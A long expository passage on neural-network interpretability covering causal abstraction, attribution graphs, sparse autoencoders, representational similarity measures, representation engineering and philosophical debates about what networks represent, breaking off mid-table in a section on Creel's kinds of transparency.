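Researchers who propose an algorithm for a network need a way to test whether the network runs it. The network's low-level details are fully known but opaque. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue that a transparent algorithm must respond to interventions in the same way as the network to be a faithful interpretation of those details.

The test starts with a high-level algorithm, written as a set of variables and a rule for computing each one. For the two pairs, the algorithm has a variable B₁ for whether the first pair matches, a variable B₂ for whether the second pair matches, and an output C that is yes when B₁ and B₂ are equal. A map then assigns each variable to some part of the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable. If we write L for the network, H for the algorithm and τ for the translation,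 causal abstraction requires

τ(L with intervention i, on input x) = H with intervention τ(i), on input τ(x).

We should get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. An experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations that the map assigns to one variable. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, but replaces those activations with the recorded ones. The same swap in the algorithm tells us what the network ought to answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the two answers agree:

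accuracy = (swaps with the same answer in both) / (all swaps tried).

A small network with hand-set weights, adapted from one in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows how this works. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1. Four hidden units compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with any negative result replaced by 0. If the first pair matches, the first two units are both 0, and if it differs, one of them is 1. Let d₁ be the sum of the first two units and d₂ the sum of the other two. The rest of the network computes

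y = |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂),

replaces a negative result with 0, and answers yes if y is 0. When only one pair differs, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is no. When both differ, the formula gives −1.98, which becomes 0, so the answer is yes.

The map groups the first two hidden units into B₁ and the next two into B₂, and ignores the later ones. It also reduces each pair's values to two, "match" if the units are equal and "differ" otherwise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any map of this kind consists of dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Here are three swaps of B₁.

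| Base | Answer before the swap | Source | B₁ and B₂ after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Network's y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | yes | 1, 0, 1, 1 | differs, matches | no | 0.01 | no |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | no | 1, 0, 1, 1 | differs, differs | yes | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | no | 0, 0, 1, 1 | matches, matches | yes | 0 | yes |

The network and the algorithm agree on all 256 combinations of base and source, so the accuracy is 100%. If we kept the same algorithm but mapped B₁ to the first hidden unit alone, they would agree on only 176 of the 256, or 69%. For example, if the base pair is 0, 1, the second hidden unit is on. Copying the first unit's value from a source whose two values match leaves the second unit on, so the network still treats the values in the base pair as different.

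According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score measures how well the algorithm approximates the network. On a yes-or-no task, a score near 50% is no better than guessing.

### Finding the steps in trained networks

Training rarely produces such tidy units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes "and". Its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

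h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, replacing the base's first input with the source's should make the algorithm answer yes. Copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers no. But if the experimenter rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate, and rotates them forward again, the total is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the network answers yes. The network therefore represents the two inputs separately, along directions that don't line up with its units.

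Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a suitable rotation while the network and the proposed algorithm stay fixed. They tested it on a network that had learned the task with two pairs and could solve it for objects it had never seen. In the first hidden layer, the algorithm with both matching judgements scored up to 100%. Maps that tied each variable to whole neurons reached 60% in a systematic search, and 73% when the experimenters chose the neurons closest to the learned rotation. In the third layer, the learned rotation reached at most 53%.

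One of the rival algorithms they tested represents only the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. It solves the task perfectly, but it never scored above 55% as a description of the network. They also could not break down the network's representation of "the first pair matches" into a representation of the first object's identity, so the network seems to have computed the relation itself by that point.

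The result was different for BERT, which they tested on whether one sentence follows from another. An algorithm that checks for a negation and for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", scored 100%. But the apparent representation of entailment split almost perfectly into representations of the two words, which suggests that BERT was still storing both words at that point and computed the relation between them later. An algorithm can therefore score perfectly and still put an important step in the wrong place. The researchers discovered this only by looking for structure inside the entailment variable.

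These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation. In a control experiment, the method could also raise the score of an untrained network, but only when its hidden layer was far larger than its input. If the map between the network and the algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can fit the network under modest assumptions about it, so a high score is meaningful only if the map is reasonably simple.

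*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies a faster version of the search to Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters. Alpaca's task was to say whether a price lies between two given amounts. Its activations matched an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the price is above the lower amount and one for whether it is below the upper amount.

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that algorithms like these are valuable because they help us predict behaviour on untested inputs. A child who solves the task with faces and shapes by comparing two judgements of sameness should also manage it with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. They cite later work in which finding a network's causal variables helped predict its behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. But they also say that running an algorithm, in the formal sense, doesn't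 guarantee that such predictions will hold. The network has to handle new inputs through the same internal states, and researchers may need to understand how it learns before they can tell whether it will. This weakens the claim that knowing the steps is enough for prediction, but gives no reason to think the steps are unnecessary.

### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction requires researchers to propose an algorithm before looking for it in the network, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes as a "what-then-where" strategy. This limits its use on large models, because nobody has a good candidate algorithm for most things a language model does. Attribution graphs, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, start from the network's own features instead.

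Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers called MLPs, which process the information at each word. An MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the MLPs do to their inputs. They call the model with this substitute in place the replacement model.

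The replacement model only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back as separate terms and hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. With these changes, the replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

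With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is easy to calculate. It is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the total weight of the paths between them:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The graph has a node for each active feature, input word, error term and likely output, and each arrow represents one node's influence on another. Since a full graph is too large to read, the researchers remove the nodes that contribute little to the output, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

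Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital city. Together with the Texas features, these promote "Austin". A weaker path also runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both a two-step procedure and a shortcut.

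The researchers tested the two-step account by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, since replacing a representation it did not use would not have changed the answer. It also shows that the next step can work with a different state.

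They estimate that their graphs give a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only part of the mechanism. Sometimes too much of the calculation is in the error terms. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, it also can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which may be the most important step. Each graph covers only one prompt, so although the swap from Texas to California suggests a general procedure for capitals, researchers would have to show that the same steps occur across many prompts to establish one.

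### Models that are readable by design

Some researchers conclude from the difficulty of recovering algorithms that people should instead build models they can read. Cynthia Rudin made this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She mainly criticised explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. People who rely on the explanation in a decision about somebody's liberty or health may not know whether it is wrong in that case.

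Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years from their age, sex and number of previous offences. Anyone can check and dispute the rules, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that may use more than 130 pieces of information.

Her objection applies less to circuit research, because circuit researchers examine the original network's parts and test their claims by intervention. But their accounts are still approximations. If an account holds for 95% of swaps, a judge or a doctor can't tell from it whether the present case is among the other 5%.

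The usual reply to Rudin is that accuracy may suffer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this possible loss an "interpretability tax". Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as a person's age and criminal record. Nobody has written a list of rules that can do what a language model does, and nobody will if Lillicrap and Kording are right about how many particular facts such a system must store. For language, a more realistic aim is to train a neural network so that its steps are easier to find.

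In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Forcing weights to zero left each unit connected to only a few others, which discourages a network from spreading one computation over many units. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

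One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that does this, an early layer computes one signal that indicates a quotation mark of either kind and another that distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output. The researchers could trace this computation from individual weights, without a separately trained dictionary of features.

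Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two, which depends on how deeply a list is nested. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The researchers tried longer lists and found this error. To predict it, they needed to know how the model calculates nesting depth, not just that the model represents it.

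Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser produces simpler circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than commercial models have. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, hoping to use the sparse models to interpret the ordinary ones. These results are preliminary.

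## The case that representations and their relations are enough

Anyone can download a trained image classifier and examine it without knowing much about its origin. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) argue that interpretation techniques should work on trained models "no matter how they were trained and who trained them". They treat interpretation as independent of efforts to improve learning algorithms.

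One example concerns two image classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. Researchers used relevance propagation to find out what each one relied on. This method divides a classifier's score for "horse" among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until every pixel has a share. In a deep network, most of the score went to the outline of the horse. In an older kind of classifier, most of it went to a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of the horse pictures. Removing the tag from the test pictures would make the older classifier much less accurate and leave the deep network's answers unchanged. Someone who looked through the training photographs might have suspected the tag, but would still have had to examine the trained classifier to find out whether it relied on the tag.

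Montavon and colleagues set out to describe what a network does in terms of its inputs, leaving its internal representations aside. They argue only that interpreters can do without the training procedure, not that representations are enough. Someone who thinks they are enough must also explain why we should look inside the network and why we can stop before recovering the algorithm it has learned.

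### Concepts, beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) divides the study of a network's internal mechanisms into two projects. Algorithmic interpretability tries to state the algorithms a network executes, for example by finding circuits. Representational interpretability tries to say what its internal states stand for. Chalmers concentrates on representations because they have a clear role in AI safety, AI ethics and the scientific study of AI systems. A safety researcher, for instance, wants to know a system's goals and its model of the world.

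Knowing which concepts are active in a model doesn't tell us which proposition (something that can be true or false) it represents, or what attitude it has to that proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell these apart, we need to know how the concepts combine. We also need to know the model's attitude, because a system that represents an earthquake may have concluded that one has happened, or it may have an earthquake as its goal. Chalmers therefore separates conceptual interpretability, which identifies concepts, from propositional interpretability, which identifies attitudes to propositions, such as belief, desire and degree of confidence. He allows readers who doubt that a network has a mind to substitute "models", "goals" and "probabilities" for these terms.

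Researchers have begun to read propositions from models' activations. Chalmers describes an experiment by Feng and co-authors (2024), who gave a language model short passages about which people live in which countries. One probe identified the names and another the countries. When a model links a name with a country, their activation vectors have matching values in one part of the activation space. A third probe used this match to pair each name with its country, so the researchers could read off "Greg lives in Italy" and not just a list of people and places. The method only works for kinds of statement that the researchers have chosen in advance.

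Chalmers would like to go much further and build a system for "thought logging", which would record an AI system's attitudes as they change. In a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be impossible, since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. The log would have to be restricted, for example to judgements active at the time. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

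A thought-logging system would take "the algorithmic facts" about a network as its input. Chalmers includes the network's structure, weights and activations among these facts, so anyone with full access to a model already has them and doesn't need to recover the algorithm first. Thought logging would turn this unreadable record into a list of attitudes, and nobody would need to write down the steps in between.

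The difference between a belief and a goal is a bigger problem for the idea that representations are enough. Chalmers notes that theories of mental content usually appeal to both the information a state carries about the world and how the system uses it. Two states about an earthquake may differ only in how they are used. If strengthening a state makes the system warn people, the state is probably working like a belief, but if it makes the system try to cause an earthquake, the state is working like a goal. To tell them apart, an interpreter therefore has to know something about what the network does with the state. This is more than a list of what the states represent but less than the learned algorithm, because the test shows a state's effect without showing how the network produces it.

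Chalmers also admits that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one based on attitudes. He claims only that attitudes are easier for people to understand, give reasons for an action and capture generalisations that a list of computations would miss. He doesn't think there is a single best explanation. Yetman illustrates the point about generalisations with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes. An explanation that says the squirrel represents the feeder and the layout of the garden covers every route, while one in terms of its muscles and nerve cells would be different for each.

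### Comparing patterns of similarity

Two networks that represent the same things may do so with different units, so we may learn nothing about one by describing the other's units. One alternative is to describe how the representations relate to one another. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed this for human minds in 1970, under the name second-order isomorphism. If squares are more like rectangles than like flashes of green light, the mental representation of a square should be more like that of a rectangle than that of a green flash, though it doesn't have to be square itself. The resemblance is between the relations among the objects and the relations among their representations. Shepard and Chipman asked people to judge how similar the shapes of 15 American states were, first from the names alone and later from outlines. The two sets of judgements largely agreed,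 which suggests that their mental images preserved the relations among the real shapes.

Neuroscientists later ran into the problem of matching units when they compared computer models with brain recordings. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that a direct comparison requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which cell or point in a brain scan. Their method avoids this by having an experimenter show both systems the same stimuli and measure, within each system, how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ. Each system's results form a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix, and the experimenter compares the two tables.

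Suppose four networks each have two units in a hidden layer, and we give each network four separate pictures, of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck. The activations are as follows.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.87, 0.50) | (3, 0) |
| Car | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | (−1.50, 2.60) | (0, 1) |
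| Truck | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | (−0.63, 3.10) | (3, 1) |

Network B is network A rotated by 90 degrees. Their first units don't match, because A's separates the dog from the cat and B's separates the vehicles from the animals. Their second units don't match either. But because the rotation is exactly 90 degrees, B's units are A's in the opposite order, with one sign reversed, so a researcher could still pair them up. Network C is network A rotated by 30 degrees. Each of its units mixes both distinctions, so they can't be paired with A's. Yet the distances between the representations are the same in all three networks.

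| Pair | Distance in A, B and C | Distance in D |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 3 |
| Car and truck | 1 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 3 | 1 |
| Dog and truck | 3 | 1 |
| Cat and truck | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Dog and car | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The distances in A have a correlation of 1 with those in B and with those in C. Their correlation with the distances in D is −0.38, because the cat is closer to the car than to the dog in D.

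Machine learning researchers more often use linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls their de facto standard. Let X be the table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average from its entries,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

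The double bars mean that we square every entry in a table, add up the squares and take the square root. Each entry of YᵀX pairs a unit from one network with a unit from the other, and is large when the two units rise and fall together. For A and B, the formula gives 82 / (√82 × √82) = 1. For A and D, it gives 18/82, or about 0.22.

Linear CKA doesn't depend on which units carry the information. Rotating or reflecting a network's activations, shifting them all by the same amount, or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score. Stretching some axes more than others does. Network D is network A with one axis stretched to three times its length and the other shrunk to a third. A probe could still read both "animal or vehicle" and "cat or dog" from D without error. The two networks make the same distinctions but weight them differently, so a low score doesn't show that one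 lacks information the other has.

People who use these methods see discarding the units as an advantage. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) say that a good description of a brain region should not depend on individual differences that don't affect the computation. But a method that discards so much can mislead researchers about what remains, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that similarity analysis has led to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

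The comparisons can also reveal differences that task scores don't show. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments that compare people's judgements of similarity with the activations of image classifiers. The two often correlate, but classifiers that are better at recognising objects often agree less well with people, the opposite of what one might expect from their accuracy alone.

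### Whether similarity fixes content

Some philosophers have made the stronger claim that relations among representations determine what the representations mean. Paul Churchland argued that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that its meaning depends on where it lies relative to other concepts. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the axes mean the same thing in both. If one person's axes stand for brightness and size and another's for loudness and price, two concepts that both lie at (2, 5) need not be similar in meaning. The theory would therefore have to assume what the axes mean, when meaning is what it was supposed to explain.

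Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered this objection with an experiment. They trained small networks to classify colours, using different codes for the inputs and different numbers of hidden units, so the networks had no axes in common. Then they measured the distances between the hidden representations within each network and correlated them across networks, much as in the example above. The distances turned out to be similar. Churchland took this up in 1998 as an answer to Fodor and Lepore, since it shows that we can compare two spaces without first interpreting their axes. (Whether networks in general end up with similar representations is a separate question.)

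The comparison still doesn't show what the representations are about. In network A, the four points form a rectangle. If we had only the distances, without labels, we could swap the cat with the dog and the car with the truck, and every distance would still be right. We could also swap the animals with the vehicles. In all, four labellings fit the distances equally well. In a real experiment, we know which point stands for the cat because the experimenter showed the network a cat. We could not have worked this out from the distances alone. Muttenthaler and colleagues express a similar reservation when they say that similarity methods leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

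A larger and less regular set of representations is harder to mislabel. Suppose network A also represents a wolf, at (2, 0). The wolf is 1 unit from the dog, 2 from the cat, 3.16 from the truck and 3.61 from the car. Each point now has a different set of distances to the others, so only one labelling with these five names fits. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a method by Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) that uses such irregularity to match the concepts in two systems without any known pairs. Later work suggests that people's everyday concepts have enough structure for this matching.

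Even so, five towns on a map could lie at the same relative distances as the representations of our five pictures, so the distances can't make those representations be about animals and vehicles. If Churchland's claim is about distances alone, this defeats it. But it does little harm to the case for interpreting networks through their representations, because interpreters can also choose the inputs and watch the outputs. A few links from representations to inputs or outputs may be enough to settle the meaning of many related representations.

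There is also some evidence that language models use relations in this way. Patel and Pavlick (2022), whose work Yetman reviews, gave a model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the colour spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model could hardly have memorised these pairings, but it scored 36%. When the researchers destroyed the relations by assigning names at random, the score fell to 13%. The experiment tested only behaviour, so it doesn't locate a colour space inside the model, but it suggests that the model could use the relations among colours when the individual pairings were unfamiliar.

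### Finding features as directions

To use this in practice, researchers have to find the representations. They usually look for directions in activation space, because a feature need not have its own unit. In network C, each unit responds differently to the cat and the dog. But if we multiply the first unit's activation by −0.5 and the second's by 0.87 and add the results, we get 0 for both animals and about 3 for both vehicles. The direction (−0.5, 0.87) therefore represents "vehicle", at least for reading it from the activations.

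A linear probe finds such directions from labelled examples. It computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the vector of activations, w is the direction and b is a constant, and training adjusts w and b until the score separates, say, vehicles from animals. The researcher has to decide beforehand which property to look for and must know the correct answer for each example. This is a severe limit on thought logging, which is supposed to include thoughts that nobody anticipated.

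Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Each one is a small network with a single hidden layer that takes in an activation vector x from the model under study and tries to reproduce it:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The hidden layer f usually has many more units than x has entries. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of f says how strongly that direction is present. In a common version, training minimises

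‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises activity in the hidden layer, and λ sets how much this counts.

The second term is needed because a large dictionary offers many ways to write the same vector. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model's activations are (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could write this as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or as twice the third, with a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that a description with few active features will pick out directions the model itself uses, but the formula rewards only short and accurate descriptions. It has no term for meaning or for the model's later computations.

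Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). According to Chalmers, their largest autoencoder had 34 million hidden units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit, or feature, responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, the model began to talk about the bridge obsessively. The evidence for this interpretation therefore covers both what activates the feature and what the feature causes. Just under half of the units appeared to be interpretable, although the interpretations came from Claude itself.

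Chalmers considers this an impressive step towards conceptual interpretability, with several gaps. The bridge feature also responds to some other bridges. Only a little over half of London's boroughs had their own feature. Another feature is active when the model flatters its user, but it may mark a behavioural tendency, since a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Since a model can represent far more propositions than any dictionary has entries, most propositions will have to be combinations of features. Even if an autoencoder listed the concepts active at each word, we still couldn't tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". Autoencoders trained on the same model can also produce different dictionaries, which makes it harder to treat any one dictionary as the model's own list of concepts.

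### Working from the top down

Most work on circuits starts with small components and tries to build an explanation of behaviour from them. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and his co-authors proposed starting instead with something people care about, such as honesty, and looking for its representation in the activity of whole layers. They likened this to the branch of cognitive neuroscience that studies patterns across populations of brain cells rather than the connections between individual cells.

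Their basic method has three steps. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in the concept of interest, for example by telling the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a dishonest person in the other. The researcher then records the activations for each prompt, takes the difference within each pair, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Call this direction v. To read the concept from a new vector of activations h, the researcher computes v · h. To control the model, the researcher replaces h with

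h + αv,

where α is a positive number to increase honesty and a negative one to reduce it. If v is (1, 0) and the activations are (0.5, 2), the reading is 0.5. Setting α to 2 changes the activations to (2.5, 2) and the reading to 2.5. Everything the model computes afterwards starts from the altered activations, and nobody has to know what those computations are.

Reading and control correspond to the two tests for a representation, decodability and causal effect. Zou and his co-authors also proposed removing a representation to see whether an ability disappears, and restoring it to see whether the ability returns. These tests are necessary because the prompts may differ in more than one way. A model told to be dishonest may represent deceit, but it may also represent fiction or role-play. The direction could stand for any of these, and adding it might still make the answers less honest. An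 interpreter has to vary the prompts and check for side effects before calling the direction "honesty". Benchmarks are needed to measure how reliably such steering works.

Dan Hendrycks, one of the co-authors, later made the general argument with Laura Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think a large language model is probably too complex to reduce to a mechanism that a person can grasp. As systems grow more complex, scientists usually turn to higher-level patterns instead of following every small interaction. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend doing the same for AI and favour representation engineering over the search for circuits.

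The representation engineers' argument resembles the gas analogy that Lillicrap and Kording rejected, but it requires less. The engineers don't want a short description that could replace the network, because they leave the network in place and read or change a few quantities inside it. Similarly, a doctor can take a patient's temperature and lower it with a drug without a compact model of the patient.

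In the same example, the doctor can tell from the temperature that something is wrong, but may need to know the cause of the fever to choose a treatment. Likewise, a reading for honesty could show that a model's answer is probably deceptive without showing what led to the deception, or whether the model would deceive in an untested situation. Complexity rules out a readable account of everything, but it is no reason to avoid tracing the steps behind a single behaviour, as researchers did for the closing of quotation marks.

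### Whether an opaque algorithm hides the representations

Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science, raises a more basic objection by asking how anyone can know that the hidden units represent anything in particular if nobody knows the algorithm. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that helps a system do something, and he accepts that deep networks have plenty of these. In the relational sense, a scientific model represents its target by corresponding to it, as a scale model of a bridge does. Many parts of a fine-grained model each stand for some part of the target. A highly idealised model still has a target, but most of its parts don't stand for anything specific.

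Duede argues that we have no good reason, in general, to regard deep networks as fine-grained models. Their inputs and outputs clearly refer to things in the world, such as a person's height and weight. But he says we can't directly assess whether the hidden units relate to parts of the target, because we don't know the high-level rules that connect inputs with outputs. We also can't directly assess how any particular unit would do so, because we don't know how the weights carry out those rules. This leaves indirect evidence, which he finds weak.

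A team of materials scientists trained a network to predict the energy involved in forming a compound from its elements. They found that activations in the first layer grouped the elements by place in the periodic table, while later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that the researchers assumed the layers had chemical content and then found patterns that fitted the assumption. The criticism is fair on the evidence he describes, because the researchers had only observed activations and had not shown that the network used the information about the elements.

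An experiment can supply the missing evidence even when the algorithm is unknown. In the best-known case, which both Chalmers and Yetman discuss, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on millions of transcripts of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and capture each other's. The transcripts listed only the moves, not the rules or the board. After training, up to 99.99% of the model's proposed moves were legal. To check that it wasn't just repeating games it had seen, the researchers trained it again without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. It still proposed legal moves 99.98% of the time.

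Yetman warns that success of this kind never proves that a system has a representation. He imagines Maha, who is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is. If she gets there, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or followed a rule she knew would lead to the school, such as taking every second right turn. The Othello researchers therefore looked inside the model. They trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations, and the probes could detect, for instance, whether there was a black disc on the square e4. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black disc on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the model then chose moves that suited the altered board.

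The researchers could establish what some of the model's hidden states stood for without knowing the algorithm by which it chose its moves. They knew the real board at each step and could read it from the activations. When they changed the board state encoded there, the model's behaviour changed as they would expect from the new state. The activations also matched the board square by square, which is the kind of detail Duede requires of a fine-grained model.

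Duede also argues from the way networks distribute information over many units. If every unit helps to represent everything, he argues, then only the network as a whole can represent anything. A small change in the training, such as one more example, would also alter what each unit contributes, so it would be a mistake to give a unit a fixed meaning. Duede is right to be cautious about individual units, but the researchers could change the model's representation of one square without replacing the whole network, so a distributed representation can still have separable parts. The contribution of each unit may also change while the representations keep their relations, as it does between networks A and C. The argument undermines only the search for meaning in individual units, which researchers who look for directions have already given up.

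Duede's conclusion was about networks in general, and one model of a board game can't refute it. The Othello experiment worked because the researchers could calculate the true state of the board after every move. Chalmers points out that such knowledge is much harder to get outside artificial settings. It is hardest to get in the case that most concerns Duede, where scientists hope to learn about an undiscovered mechanism by examining a network that predicts its effects. Nobody can train a probe to find a mechanism that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder may find an unfamiliar feature that affects the network's predictions, but that would show only that the network uses the feature. The scientists would have to study the material or cell itself to find out whether the feature corresponds to anything in it.

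## The view that the required level depends on who is asking and why

A chemist who hopes to learn about materials from a neural network and an engineer who has to repair it need to know different things about it. Pluralists therefore hold that whether someone needs an account of the network's training, algorithm or representations depends on who they are and what they will do with the answer.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik defines opacity relative to a person, so the same network can be transparent to one person and opaque to another. He adopts Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". For Zednik, an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the output. It could be a magnetised register in the hardware, a string of binary digits or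 a goal. He considers all these kinds of explanation legitimate, but a list of weights that helps an engineer may be useless to a bank's customer.

### Knowing the algorithm, the code or the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three things people may want to know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Creel argues that having one of these doesn't guarantee either of the others.

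Climate modellers often lack functional transparency. They combine separate models of the oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and over the years they add "kludges", local fixes that make the software work but have no basis in theory. The combined model may still appear to follow a tidy algorithm after the fixes have changed what it computes. Modellers then can't tell whether a surprising forecast comes from the physics or from a fix.

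Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same function with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew what both packages were meant to calculate, but when they compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed.

Run transparency matters for telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data, however good the algorithm and code are. Creel's second example is a score that some judges see for a defendant's risk of reoffending. If the score relies on past arrests, and the police arrest members of one race more often for the same crimes, the bias enters through the data, and nobody could find it by reading the code.

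Trained networks mainly lack functional transparency, because even a full trace of a network's calculation isn't enough to identify the algorithm the network has learned. Creel also uses the term to cover knowledge of the learning algorithm, but she encourages others to subdivide it.

Creel's scheme also allows for partial transparency. The method LIME changes an input slightly in many ways, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum that matches the system near that input. For a medical system, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the factors behind a diagnosis of flu. Doctors can use such a list, but they would learn nothing from a full trace of the calculation. Creel therefore counts the list as functional transparency about one decision, although the system itself never produces one.

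To see how far such a list can be trusted, suppose a system multiplies the severity of a patient's sneezing, *x*, by the severity of the headache, *z*. Near a patient with *x* = 1 and *z* = 1, the best weighted sum is approximately *x* + *z* − 1.

| Patient | System's score, *xz* | Simple explanation, *x* + *z* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
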